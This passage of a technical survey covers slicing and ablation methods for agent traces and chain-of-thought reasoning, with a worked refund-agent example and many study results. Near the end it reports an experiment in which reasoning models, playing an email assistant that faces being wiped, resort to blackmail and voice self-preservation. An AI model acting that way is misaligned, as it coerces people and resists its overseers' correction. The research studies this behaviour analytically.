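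Observation-based slicing is a form of ablation. It applies the removal test to lines of code, but each accepted deletion stays in force while the slicer tries the next. Binkley and colleagues show why that matters with a program in which `a` and `b` start at 0. The program sets both to 1, then divides 5 by their sum. Deleting either assignment leaves the program's final output unchanged, but deleting both makes the program divide by zero. Critical slicing, an older method, tests each line separately against the full program and then deletes every line that passed. It would remove both assignments, just as testing one call at a time would flag both exchange-rate lookups in the refund trace. Observation-based slicing keeps one of the assignments, and which one depends on the order of deletion.

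Critical slicing produced a valid slice in only 11 of 37 tests. In most of the other 26, the remaining code no longer compiled, which cannot happen to a trace. Five slices compiled but failed to reproduce the original values. These failures are more worrying for anyone pruning a trace, because no compiler would catch them.

Observation-based slicing can miss dependencies that its test inputs don't exercise. The refund slice above prints 108 for any delivery date, including one 45 days ago. If the tests had included a late return, the slicer would have had to keep lines 3, 6 and 7. In a later paper, *ORBS and the limits of static slicing*, Binkley, Gold and colleagues (2015) acknowledge that the method can only under-approximate the true slice, so it may leave out statements that belong there.

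A deletion can also succeed by luck. Binkley and Moonen (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Execution Environment on Observation-Based Slicing*, report that the method sometimes produces unintuitive slices, and investigate the role of the program's environment. For instance, in a language that does not clear memory, line 5 might seem unnecessary because the memory for `share` happened to contain 1.0 already. Similarly, removing the refund policy might not change an agent's answer if the agent happens to assume a full refund.

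Slicing two source files of the Unix shell `bash`, which total 10,804 lines, took 5,370 executions and almost six hours on a standard PC.

### Why a safe slice of a trace keeps every step

Slicing by dependences doesn't require rerunning the program, and it is trustworthy because the programming language's rules determine which variables each statement can read and set. Line 8 does not name `tier`, and no chain of other statements connects `tier` to line 8, so the loyalty tier cannot affect the refund. The rules also determine where a value came from. If two lines each looked up an exchange rate and stored it in `rate`, the second value would overwrite the first, and only the second line would be in the dynamic slice. In an agent's context, however, both copies of 0.90 remain.

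Weiser faced a similar problem when a program called a routine whose code was unavailable. He assumed the worst, that the routine reads and changes every variable it can reach. A call to a language model is a routine of this kind, because the model's code does not show which parts of the prompt will affect the output, and the model can reach the whole context.

The model's internal workings don't narrow this down much. Most current language models are transformers, in which an operation called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. At position $t$, the model gives each position $i$ up to and including $t$ a score $s_{ti}$ and converts the scores into weights:

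$$a_{ti} = \frac{e^{s_{ti}}}{\sum_{j \le t} e^{s_{tj}}}.$$

An exponential is never zero, so every earlier token gets some weight. Some layers ignore tokens beyond a fixed distance, but information from them can still travel through the tokens in between.

*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a small change to a transformer's input can affect the output only if a path of attention connects them. An input with no such path could safely be dropped, but in practice the model attends to every input at least a little. The paper also proves that a low attention weight does not rule out an input, since the model can attend to a passage only slightly and still base its output on it. A high weight does not prove that the model used an input either. In one example, the model attends to a delimiter, a marker separating parts of the prompt, that plays no part in its answer.

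A strictly safe slice of the refund trace therefore has an edge from every call to each later call and to the answer, 36 edges in all. Tracing these edges back from the answer reaches all eight calls, including the loyalty tier and the confirmation email. The slice could exclude a call only if its output never entered a context that led to the answer. Zhao (2026), in *GRADE*, calls the assumption that each step depends on everything before it "full history" and finds that a dependency graph built on it reflects only the size of the run.

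Security researchers accept a similar rule because missing a dependence could be dangerous. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a basic scheme in which a model's response inherits the security labels of every message and tool description in its input. If one web page in the context is untrusted, everything the model writes afterwards is also untrusted. The paper describes this as sound but possibly too conservative.

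How much a safe slice overstates depends on how often models ignore their inputs. Xu and colleagues examined single model calls in 2,103 groups of related open-source repositories and found that 12–14% of the inputs did not reach the output. A standard slicer keeps all the ordinary code that prepares each input, even one that the model ignores. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) reports that where an ignored input had such code behind it, leaving that code out shortened the slice by 23% on average. Agents may ignore a larger share of their inputs than single model calls do, given how many tool outputs Park and colleagues found unused.

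Leaving something out of a slice of a trace because the model seems not to have used it is a guess. Logs can inform the guess, for example by showing that two steps accessed the same file, but Zhao points out that shared access does not prove that one step relied on the other. In *From Trace to Fix*, Huang and Lim (2026) use such links to look for the source of an agent's failure, and they also do not treat a link as proof of cause.

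Xu and colleagues use a classifier, trained on labelled examples, to infer from attention patterns which inputs the model used. When they allowed it to miss 1% of the used inputs, it removed between 43.9% and 65.6% of the unused ones, depending on the model. That error rate applies to a single call. If a step influenced the answer only through a chain of eight calls, and the misses were independent, the chance of losing the connection would be $1 - 0.99^8$, or about 8%.

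## How can an agent's log be sliced, and what do slices find?

An agent's log lists its steps in order but seldom records which earlier outputs each step used. To get a slice smaller than the whole trace, an analyst has to infer the edges of the dependency graph. The evidence for an edge can be text that two steps share, similarity in meaning, a language model's judgement, or a change in the agent's environment. The backward search then works the same way as it does for ordinary code.

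### Matching identifiers and values

Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTTRAILS*, start with exact matches. Their software turns a log into a graph of tool calls and the pieces of data that the calls produce. For each piece of data $e_j$ from call $j$, it collects a set of identifying strings $K(e_j)$, such as a storage ID or a filename. It draws an edge to a later call $c_i$ if that call's arguments mention one of them:

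$$e_j \to c_i \quad \text{if} \quad K(e_j) \cap \mathrm{refs}(c_i.\mathrm{args}) \neq \emptyset \ \text{ and } \ j < i.$$

The condition $j < i$ lets data flow only forwards in time, so the graph never contains a cycle.

In the refund trace, the customer number C-17 is the only identifier that a tool returned and the agent reused, since the order number came from the user. Matching identifiers alone gives two edges, from call 1 to the loyalty lookup and from call 1 to the email, and neither leads to the answer. A useful slice also requires matching ordinary values and counting the final answer as a step where they can be reused.

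| From | To | Shared text |
|---|---|---|
| 1, order | 2, customer | C-17 |
| 1, order | 7, calculator | 120 |
| 1, order | 8, confirmation | C-17 |
| 5, first rate | 7, calculator | 0.90 |
| 6, second rate | 7, calculator | 0.90 |
| 7, calculator | answer | 108 |

The search backward from the answer reaches call 7, and then calls 1, 5 and 6. It correctly drops call 2, the loyalty lookup, which received something from call 1 but passed nothing on. It drops the email for the same reason. Call 7 stays in the slice because matching shows only where a number appeared earlier, not whether the agent needed the tool. Both exchange-rate lookups also stay, so the slice avoids wrongly flagging both.

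The search wrongly drops call 4, the delivery date, because a control dependence leaves no copied value to match. It misses the policy in call 3 for a similar reason. Matching against the agent's reasoning as well as its tool arguments would sometimes help. If the agent had written "12 days is within the 30-day limit, so the refund is 120 × 0.90", a chain of shared values would link both calls to the answer. But Codex and Claude Code encrypt the reasoning in their logs, so analysts cannot match against it there.

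Matching can also create false edges by chance. A substring search would find the "12" of the delivery date inside the price of "120", and would keep call 4 because of that coincidence. Matching whole numbers avoids this, but if call 2 had returned a balance of 120 loyalty points, it would still link the useless loyalty lookup to the calculator. The analyst could accept only distinctive strings, but 120 and 0.90 are not distinctive, so the slice would lose the price and the exchange rate.

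Chance matches matter more in long traces because the number of pairs of calls grows with the square of the length. A trace of 100 calls has 4,950 pairs, so if one pair in a hundred shared a value by accident, the graph would contain about 50 false edges. A false edge can pull an inert step into the slice, where it goes undetected. A missing edge can cause a false positive by leaving out a step that influenced the answer. Making the matching rule stricter or looser usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

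### Looser matches and labels from a language model

Exact matching also fails when the agent rewords what it read. An agent that read "0.90" might write "0.9" or "90 cents to the dollar", and one that read "full refund" might write "the whole amount". A program can convert numbers to a standard form, but matching the other rewordings requires comparing meanings.

Wu and colleagues' software therefore also looks for weaker evidence, such as search terms, table columns or values that appear in both an earlier result and a later request. It stores these matches as candidates. A language model then reviews the draft graph and the candidates and proposes changes. The software accepts only changes that refer to existing nodes, respect the order of events and fit the graph's format. Users can still see whether an edge came from an exact match, a weaker match or the model.

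These checks test only the form of an edge, so a false edge from the loyalty tier to the calculator would pass all of them. To measure accuracy, Wu and colleagues annotated 10 traces by hand and found 234 edges, or about 23 per trace. They call their early results "promising" but had not finished the full evaluation, so the method's error rate is unknown.

They have the model judge selected candidates because asking it to find every dependency in a full trace does not scale well. Park and colleagues instead had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna go through each turn in their benchmark runs and list the earlier turns whose tool or model outputs that turn depended on.

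A model that labels dependencies can recognise ones that leave no shared text. For example, it can compare 12 days with the 30-day limit and infer that the delivery date mattered. But it may draw that edge because a sensible agent would have used the date, even if this agent assumed a full refund without checking. The trace would look the same in both cases unless the agent wrote down its reasons. Labelling therefore reduces errors from paraphrase and control dependence, but adds some edges that are plausible and wrong.

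The labels can also show how two steps are related. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has a language model choose among six types of relation when it searches for the cause of an agent's failure. One step may build on another, repeat it, correct it, introduce a new error, or have no influence on it. The sixth type is a dead end, a step whose output is not used in later reasoning or in the answer.

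In the refund trace, the loyalty lookup would be a dead end, while the second exchange-rate lookup would probably count as a repetition. This distinction is useful because a slice based on shared values keeps both rate lookups and marks neither as a duplicate. But Rafi and colleagues' method usually drops repetitions from its list of suspects, so it relies on the model to judge correctly that the second lookup added no new evidence. The method also divides the trace into separate windows, and Rafi and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss dependencies between distant steps.

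### Comparing the environment before and after each action

Some actions affect later ones by changing the environment, without passing on any text. In a text adventure, asking a technician about a locked gate might make it possible to search a desk, although the command "search desk" repeats nothing the technician said. *Success Leaves Detours* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) finds such links by comparing the environment's state before and after each action. The method is meant to extract a short, reusable procedure from an agent's earlier attempts at a task.

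The state $s_t$ records facts such as the agent's location, its possessions, the objects in view and the actions currently available. The effect of action $a_t$ is the set of facts that are newly true afterwards:

$$\mathrm{Eff}_t = \mathrm{Diff}^{+}(s_t, s_{t+1}).$$

The slice starts from a set $R$ of facts that still need an explanation. At first, $R$ holds only the facts that define success, such as the gate being open. The program then reads the attempt backwards and keeps an action if it produced something in $R$, that is, if $\mathrm{Eff}_t \cap R \neq \emptyset$. After keeping an action, it updates the set:

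$$R \leftarrow (R \setminus \mathrm{Eff}_t) \cup \mathrm{Pre}(a_t).$$

This removes the facts that the action explains and adds its prerequisites, $\mathrm{Pre}(a_t)$, which must then be explained too. The table applies the rule to Chen and colleagues' example of an agent that wanders south and north, then gets an access code and opens a gate. The facts are simplified, and asking the technician is assumed to have no prerequisites.

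| Action, read backwards | Produces | Kept? | $R$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| open gate | gate open | yes | agent has code |
| take code | agent has code | yes | code in view |
| search desk | code in view | yes | desk can be searched |
| ask technician | desk can be searched | yes | empty |
| go north | new location | no | empty |
| go south | new location | no | empty |

The result depends on the prerequisites. If the technician had to be in view for the agent to ask them, and the walk north brought the agent back to that room, the rule would keep the walk north. It might then also keep the walk south, because the agent had to go south before it could return. Chen and colleagues' program can delete explicit back-and-forth movements separately, even when it has too little evidence for other pruning.

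The program estimates prerequisites from repeated attempts. For a fact $f$ and an action $a$, it compares how often the action succeeded with and without the fact:

$$\mathrm{Nec}(f, a) = \hat{P}(\text{success} \mid a, f) - \hat{P}(\text{success} \mid a, \text{not } f).$$

If the difference exceeds a threshold and both groups contain enough attempts, the fact becomes a candidate prerequisite. Chen and colleagues note that this association does not establish a cause. For instance, a fact that usually becomes true late in a game could look like a prerequisite for any action that succeeds only late in the game.

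The method was tested on text adventures, simulated science experiments and online shopping tasks, with ten attempts per task. The main score is the average share of the available points earned over the ten attempts. With the open model GPT-OSS-20B, removing the slicing stage lowered this score from 0.253 to 0.184 on the science tasks and from 0.378 to 0.312 on the adventures.

The slices helped, but a higher score doesn't show that every omitted action was inert. When the agent tried to follow an extracted procedure in the adventures, it reached the intended result only 31% of the time. Some of those failures may have happened because the slice left out a necessary action, and others because the agent started from a different situation or carried out the procedure badly.

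State comparison works less well for the refund agent. Seven of its eight calls only read or calculate, so they change nothing in the shop's systems. The only visible change is the email, which the answer did not need. The analyst would have to include what the agent has learned in the state, and would then still have to work out which information each step used.

### Graphs drawn from an agent's code

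An analyst with the agent's source code can identify possible dependencies before looking at any trace. In *AGENTFLOW*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a program that reads code written with five common agent frameworks. It draws a graph of the agents, their prompts, models, tools and shared memory, and the rules that restrict them, such as a requirement for human approval. Edges show where control or data may pass. In a sample of 60 projects, the median graph had 17 nodes and 28 edges.

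Such a graph can rule out some edges in a multi-agent system. If two agents exchange no messages and share no memory, tools or other data, one agent's search results should not have influenced the other. The graph can also show a route that a log may not show clearly, such as one agent writing to a memory that another reads. But the graph covers every run the code permits. In the refund example, a single model receives every result, so the graph can't rule out that the loyalty tier influenced the answer.

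### How much of a trace lies outside the slice

Park and colleagues used value matching to measure how much tool output agents use. They counted a line of output as used if one of its values, such as a number or a file path, appeared later in the agent's messages, commands or reasoning. By this rule, the agents used 27% of the tokens in tool outputs and nothing from 36% of the outputs.

The first figure mostly reflects waste within useful steps. Agents often open a whole file to find a few relevant lines, and they used 29% of the tokens from file reads. If a call returns 500 lines and the agent needs five of them, the call still influences what the agent does next. The 36% is therefore the better guide to inert actions, although it does not measure the size of a slice.

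It is too low in one respect, because the rule looks only for an output's first use and does not follow the chain to the answer. Suppose the refund agent had used the loyalty tier to look up that tier's benefits and then ignored them. Call 2 would count as used but still be outside the slice. A full backward search over the same matches would exclude from the slice every output the rule counts as unused, and probably some it counts as used.

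The figure is too high in other respects, because it includes outputs that, like the delivery date, affected the agent's choices even though the agent never repeated any of their values. A search that finds nothing also gives the agent no value to quote, yet it may be the reason the agent looks in a different folder. Searches took up about 43% of the agents' turns on average across the benchmark runs, so unsuccessful searches could account for a good part of the unused outputs.

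The measurements come from benchmark tasks in programming, command-line work and document search. Park and colleagues had to exclude their logs of real use because those logs recorded only the size of each tool output, not its contents. The real sessions averaged at least 84 steps, while the benchmark averages ranged from 8 to 72 depending on the model. Longer sessions might contain more abandoned work, but the benchmark figures aren't enough to confirm that.

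In the graph that GPT-6 Luna labelled, runs with less than 25,000 tokens of context had on average 1.3 calls at each level of depth, and runs with more than 100,000 had 2.7. Longer runs thus contained more lines of work that did not depend on each other. If each call had received only the context that its own line of work depended on, the models would have read 8% less input in the shortest runs and 33% less in the longest.

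That measures what individual calls didn't need, and it shows little about what the answer didn't need. For example, the order lookup and the exchange-rate lookups in the refund trace don't depend on each other, but the answer depends on the price and the rate. The measurement also left the recorded actions unchanged, so it can't show whether an agent with the smaller context would have acted the same way.

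Written reasoning can be sliced too. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how the model Qwen3-8B solved logic puzzles, planning problems and the 24 Game, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. A second language model classified each reasoning step as, for example, deriving a result, making an assumption, checking something or rejecting an option. Ordinary software then arranged the results in a tree, attaching each one to the result it was derived from. The table gives the share of reasoning tokens that were off the answer's dependency path, which runs from the root of the tree to the answer.

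| Task | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 38% | 52% |
| 24 Game | 64% | 82% |
| Planning | 86% | 93% |
| All three | 62% | 91% |

The bottom row makes the difference between correct and incorrect answers look larger than it is. Most of the incorrect answers came from the planning problems, where the off-path share was high even for correct answers. Within each task, the difference was 7 to 18 percentage points.

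A step that is off the path can still affect the answer. Suppose a model solving a logic puzzle assumes that Carol lives in house 4, finds a contradiction and tries house 6 instead. The work on house 4 is off the path because it belongs to a rejected branch. But the model moved on because of the contradiction, and in some puzzles the only way to establish the answer is to rule out the alternatives. This is another control dependence, and like the empty search, the step contributed by showing what was not the case. The off-path share therefore includes useful eliminations as well as abandoned work that had no effect.

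Li and colleagues also studied what happened after the model repeated itself, which is relevant to duplicates like calls 5 and 6. When the model derived a result a second time in the 24 Game, later steps built on the original in 67% of cases and on the copy in 3%. In the logic puzzles, the figures were 52% and 19%. These figures depend partly on the software's rules for attaching a step to the tree, because the text often doesn't show which copy the model used. Repeated checks confirmed the earlier verdict at least 95% of the time in every task. A repeated check is therefore usually a good candidate for an inert step, but the few that reverse a verdict can matter a lot.

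### Slicing backwards from a failure

Most research that slices agent traces aims to find the cause of a failure. Researchers can test such a method by planting an error at a chosen step, or by asking people to mark the step that went wrong, and then checking whether the method finds it. This tests whether the method can find one important step, but it doesn't test whether the steps outside the slice had no effect.

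*AGENTTRACE* (Wang, 2026) reports the highest accuracy. Its method searches backwards from the visible error through a graph of the log, then ranks the steps it reaches by a weighted score. It ranked the true cause first in 94.9% of 550 artificial failures, compared with 68.5% for GPT-4 reading the whole trace.

Little of this success seems to come from tracing data. Graphs averaged 14.2 edges, and only 12% of those represented one step using another's data. Another 61% joined consecutive actions by the same agent. Following edges of that kind backward through the refund trace would reach all eight calls. The ranking relied mainly on position, meaning how early a step came and how far it was from the error. Ranking by position alone found the cause in 87.3% of cases, while ranking by other features of the graph, such as the number of edges at a step, found it in 34.5%.

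The test favoured methods that rely on a step's position, because 60% of the deliberately introduced errors were at the second or third step of traces with 8 to 15 steps. Wang argues that early planning mistakes also have large effects in real systems. That may be true, but a method that has learned where errors tend to occur helps little in deciding whether a particular call was used.

Rafi and colleagues used a harder test set of 184 failed runs in which people had marked the decisive mistake. Their method summarises the trace, labels the relations between suspicious steps, and drops the steps whose effects don't seem to reach the answer. A language model then judges, without rerunning the agent, whether correcting each remaining step would have fixed the result.

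The best versions identified the exact step in 46.0% of the 126 runs by automatically designed teams of agents and in 29.1% of the 58 longer runs by hand-built systems. Removing the relation labels from a version that used GPT-5.4 Mini lowered accuracy from 42.0% to 37.3% on the first group and from 22.2% to 18.8% on the second. Those differences amount to about six runs and two runs, so they are only modest evidence that the labels helped. Removing the summaries lowered accuracy further, to 31.7% and 17.2%.

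A slice based only on copied values can miss the cause of a failure, since it would omit call 4 even if a wrong delivery date had caused the mistake. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by including control dependences. A language model reads the agent's source code and lists which components use each other's data and which ones decide what runs next. The method follows both kinds of dependence backwards from where a failure appeared, looks for the component responsible and rewrites that component's instructions.

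In one case, an agent that repairs software proofs kept calling the same repair component until it ran out of time. The slice traced the failure to an earlier component that had chosen an unsuitable repair, although the fault had seemed to lie in the repeated component. In 12 of 25 failed traces, the method traced the failure to a component earlier than the one that had seemed at fault. The method had control edges to follow because the developers had split the agent into separate components. In the refund agent, a single model makes every choice, so a graph of its code would not show that the delivery date determined the calculation.

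Chang and colleagues tested the slices indirectly, by measuring whether the rewritten instructions made the agent more successful. On a benchmark of proofs about real software, the success rate rose from 42.5% to 58.5%. But the procedure also includes choosing representative failures and rewriting instructions, and slicing seems to account for little of the gain. In a separate comparison, the full method reached 56%, while a version without the backward slicing and search for a cause reached 54%, whether the model that rewrote the instructions saw the complete trace or only the step where the failure appeared.

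Removing the dependency graph lowered the success rate to 48%, the same as the original agent's. But when random edges equal to 10% of the graph were added, the rate rose to 62%. Random edges should not improve a slice, so this suggests that chance alone can move these results by several points. The graph may well have helped, but the two-point difference from slicing is too small to show that the slices identified the right steps.

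## How do chain-of-thought tests measure the effect of one reasoning step?

Ablation is the alternative to slicing. Researchers first developed several ablation methods for the chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. A chain of thought is easier to test than a full agent run because there are no tools to call again. The analyst can edit any sentence and let the model continue from there.

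### Truncation, mistakes, paraphrases and filler

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced four tests that later researchers adapted. Lanham's team gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought for each question, with an average length of four sentences.

One test cuts the chain of thought after each sentence and makes the model answer immediately. If the answer after two sentences already matches the final one, the remaining sentences probably didn't change it. The answer with the full chain differed from the answer without any reasoning more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

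In another test, a second model inserts a mistake into one sentence of the chain, and the original model then writes the rest again and answers. In one problem, the mistake carried through the later steps into the answer. The problem involved a population in which 30% own a television and 24% of those own at least four. When the second model changed 24% to 20% in the chain, the original model calculated 6% instead of 7.2%. The options did not include 6%, and the model chose 4.67%.

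The table shows scores from both tests for four of the eight sets of questions. Each score summarises how often the answer differed from the original across all the places where the chain was cut or altered. A score of 0 means the answer never differed.

| Questions | Truncation | Mistakes | Accuracy gain from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
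| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| Easy science (ARC) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

Reasoning can influence a model's answers without improving them. It often changed the model's answers to the logic questions but hardly made them more accurate, and it made the text completions worse.

The other two tests check whether something besides the content of the reasoning could explain its effect. A longer chain gives the model more computation before it answers, so Lanham and colleagues replaced the chain with rows of filler dots of various lengths. Accuracy did not improve. The exact wording might carry information that a human reader would miss, so they had a model paraphrase the reasoning without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed about the same. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a later yes-or-no version of the filler test, which replaces the whole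 chain with three dots and counts the reasoning as unfaithful if the answer stays the same.

On seven of the eight sets of questions, reasoning also changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. Reasoning mattered less on easier addition problems, too. The same written step can therefore affect a weak model's answer but not a strong one's. For example, the calculator call in the refund trace matters only to a model that can't multiply 120 by 0.90 unaided.

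Truncation tests are more informative about whole chains than about single steps, because truncation removes a sentence and everything after it. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) forces the model to answer at every step boundary to find the shortest opening part of a chain that reaches the best accuracy. This identifies a good stopping point, but some of the steps before it may also have no effect on the answer.

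### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao and colleagues score each step separately. Let $q$ be the question, $s$ the step, $C$ the steps before it and $y^*$ the answer that the model gives after the full chain. Let $s'$ and $C'$ be altered versions of the step and of the earlier steps. The necessity term measures the effect of altering the step when the earlier reasoning is intact:

$$N(s) = P(y^* \mid q, C, s) - P(y^* \mid q, C, s').$$

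The sufficiency term measures the same effect when the earlier reasoning is altered as well:

$$S(s) = P(y^* \mid q, C', s) - P(y^* \mid q, C', s').$$

The True-Thinking Score (TTS) is the average size of the two effects:

$$\mathrm{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|N(s)| + |S(s)|\big).$$

All four probabilities come from forcing the model to answer immediately after the step. The formula ignores the sign of each effect, so a step that pushes the model away from its eventual answer also counts as influential.

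Suppose the refund agent had no calculator and wrote "120 × 0.90 = 108" and then "Check: 108 is nine-tenths of 120." To score the check, an analyst could change it to "110 is nine-tenths of 121" and change the earlier result to 106. The table gives invented probabilities that the model answers 108.

| Earlier reasoning | Check intact | Check altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
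| Altered | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The score is $(0.01 + 0.60)/2 = 0.305$. A test of necessity alone would give 0.01, because the calculation before the check already supplies the answer, and the check would seem to have almost no effect. The sufficiency term, 0.60, shows that the model would use the check if that calculation were wrong.

Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it has minimal effect on the answer, and report the share of steps that score 0.005 or less. To score that low, a step's two effects must add up to no more than one percentage point. The shares below are for MATH, a set of competition problems.

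| Model | Steps scoring 0.005 or less |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | nearly 60% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | about 35% |
| Nemotron3-Super-120B | nearly 30% |

Larger models generally had fewer low-scoring steps, but Kimi-K2.6 had more than Nemotron3-Super-120B despite being several times its size. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, and some were checks of earlier work. They were mixed in with influential steps, so cutting the end off a chain would not remove them all. High scores were rare. When a 7-billion-parameter model worked on harder competition problems, 6.4% of its steps scored above 0.3.

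The test never alters the question, so a model that can solve the problem directly will give the same answer whatever happens to the reasoning. Strong models can probably do this for many MATH problems. These shares therefore don't show that the models ignored a third or more of what they wrote. Zhao and colleagues describe the score as an approximate probe that may miss some causal routes.

### Steps without numbers

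Zhao and colleagues alter a step by raising or lowering its numbers by 1, 2 or 3. This keeps the wording and length almost the same, so a change in the model's confidence is probably due to the numbers. This method does not work for a step such as "The policy allows a full refund", which has no numbers.

They delete verbal steps instead, which is a different test. The model may be able to fill the gap left by a deletion, whereas a false number gives it an error to copy. A low score for a verbal step may therefore mean only that the gap was easy to fill. The sufficiency term is also weaker for these steps, because altering the earlier reasoning changes only its numbers. An earlier sentence that also said the refund was full would remain unchanged, so the verbal step would still look unnecessary.

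Some numbers, such as the delivery date, matter only for whether they are above or below a limit. If the agent wrote, "The parcel arrived 12 days ago, within the 30-day limit", changing each number by at most 3 would always leave the parcel within the limit, so the step would probably score close to zero, even though the range test would count the date as influential.

A small numerical change can also produce nonsense. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a model checks a trigonometric identity. The altered check contains stray exponents and plainly false equations, yet the model's confidence in its answer changes by less than one part in a hundred billion. The model may not have used the check, or it may have ignored an obviously garbled line.

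For common-sense questions, GPT-5 wrote a plausible false version of each step. For example, it changed a sentence about bookstores selling books and periodicals into one about train stations. Most scores were again low. Rewriting makes verbal steps testable, but the score then depends on which false statement GPT-5 writes.

### Letting the model continue

Forced answers can also miss a step's effect on later steps, especially when that step is a plan. Suppose the refund agent writes, "I should check when the parcel arrived." If the analyst forces an answer at that point, the agent still doesn't know the date, so the plan seems to have had no effect. The analyst then credits a later step that states the date, even though the agent looked it up because of the plan.

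Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) make this point more generally in *Thought Anchors*. If the answer depends on a sentence that the model reliably writes late in the chain, forced answers will be poor at every point before that sentence, so they can't show which earlier sentences mattered. The True-Thinking Score also relies on forced answers, which may partly explain why later steps scored higher on average.

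Bogdan and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the model finish its reasoning. To measure the importance of sentence $S_i$, they

- keep the chain up to and including $S_i$, and have the model complete it 100 times;
- keep the chain up to the point just before $S_i$, and have the model complete it 100 times, starting with a new sentence $T_i$;
- discard the completions in which $T_i$ means roughly the same as $S_i$;
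- compare the final answers in the two groups.

They call the result counterfactual importance:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big].$$

Here $A$ is the answer with the original sentence, $A'$ is the answer when that sentence is replaced by a different one, and $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from". $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero if they are identical.

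For example, suppose the parcel had arrived 45 days ago. With the sentence about checking the date, the agent answers 54 in 90% of completions and 108 in the rest. With a different sentence, it gives each answer half the time. Using natural logarithms, the importance is

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51.$$

The plan's importance now includes the effect of the lookup it led to. For the original order, delivered 12 days ago, both groups would probably answer 108, so the importance would be close to zero. Resampling varies what the model writes but not what the shop's database contains, so it can't show that a different delivery date would have changed the refund.

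Discarding restatements serves the same purpose here as in Yu and colleagues' pruning method. But the estimate becomes unreliable if fewer than about ten of the 100 replacements differ in meaning. This shortage is most likely for calculations, because the preceding text often determines what comes next.

The team tested 20 chains, averaging 144 sentences, from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. Sentences that stated a plan, expressed doubt or turned back from an earlier approach had the highest counterfactual importance. Recalled facts and calculations had lower importance, although calculations had ranked highest when measured by forced answers. A second model showed a similar pattern.

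In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It noted that the number has five digits, each corresponding to four binary digits, which suggests 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first of those 20 digits is a zero. In sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. Completions that included this sentence were correct far more often, but forcing an answer at that point did not reveal the sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

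The experiment was not designed to count inert sentences. It used problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and it excluded everything after the point where the model gave the same answer in more than 98% of completions, which is probably where many inert sentences occur.

Resampling can also measure the effect of one sentence on another. Bogdan and colleagues compare how often a later sentence, or one close to it in meaning, appears with and without the earlier one. In a problem about counting digits in page numbers, the remark "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised the probability of a particular later check by 0.32. Value matching would have missed this control dependence because no value passed from the remark to the check.

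### Ideas that come back

A model can also undo an ablation by writing the deleted idea again later. If an analyst deletes "I need the exchange rate", the refund agent will probably soon write again that it needs the rate, and still answer 108. The deleted sentence would seem to have no effect on the answer, although the agent couldn't have answered without the idea.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measure the tendency of a deleted idea to reappear, which they call resilience. They delete a sentence, let the model continue, and search the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the deleted one. If it is similar enough, they resample from that point and search again. The resilience score is the number of rounds in which the idea reappears, up to a set maximum.

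They then correct the measure of importance by using only completions in which the idea never returns:

$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big].$$

The only change from the earlier formula is that every later sentence $T_j$, not just the immediate replacement, must differ in meaning from $S_i$. The removal test for tool calls similarly does not let the agent repeat the deleted call.

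The main experiment used a fictional company's email assistant. The assistant learns that an executive plans to wipe it that afternoon and is having an affair. From each of four reasoning models, Macar and colleagues took 20 chains of thought in which the assistant resorted to blackmail, and resampled each sentence 100 times.

Statements about self-preservation, such as a claim that survival came before ethics, were the easiest to remove and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their corrected importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, so they seem to have had almost no effect on the decision. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had higher corrected importance. The uncorrected measure hid this difference because it gave similar scores to all kinds of sentence.

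The correction may exaggerate the effect of plans. A completion that ends without blackmail is unlikely to contain a plan for blackmail. Keeping only completions without the plan therefore tends to favor those with a different ending, whether or not deleting the sentence caused the difference. The same bias would raise the score for self-preservation, so its near-zero score is more convincing than the high score for plans.

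### Influence along the chain

If a model settles on its answer before it finishes writing its reasoning, the last steps should influence the answer less than the earlier ones. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong et al., 2026) tested this on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters by introducing an error at one step, deleting everything after it, and measuring the model's confidence in the correct answer.

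Their measure of confidence is the margin $M$ between the model's internal score for the correct answer and its score for the best wrong one. The effect of the error is the percentage of this margin that is lost:

$$\mathrm{NLDD} = \frac{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupt}}}{|M_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100.$$

Normalized logit difference decay (NLDD) is 100 when the margin vanishes and negative when the error makes the model more confident in the correct answer.

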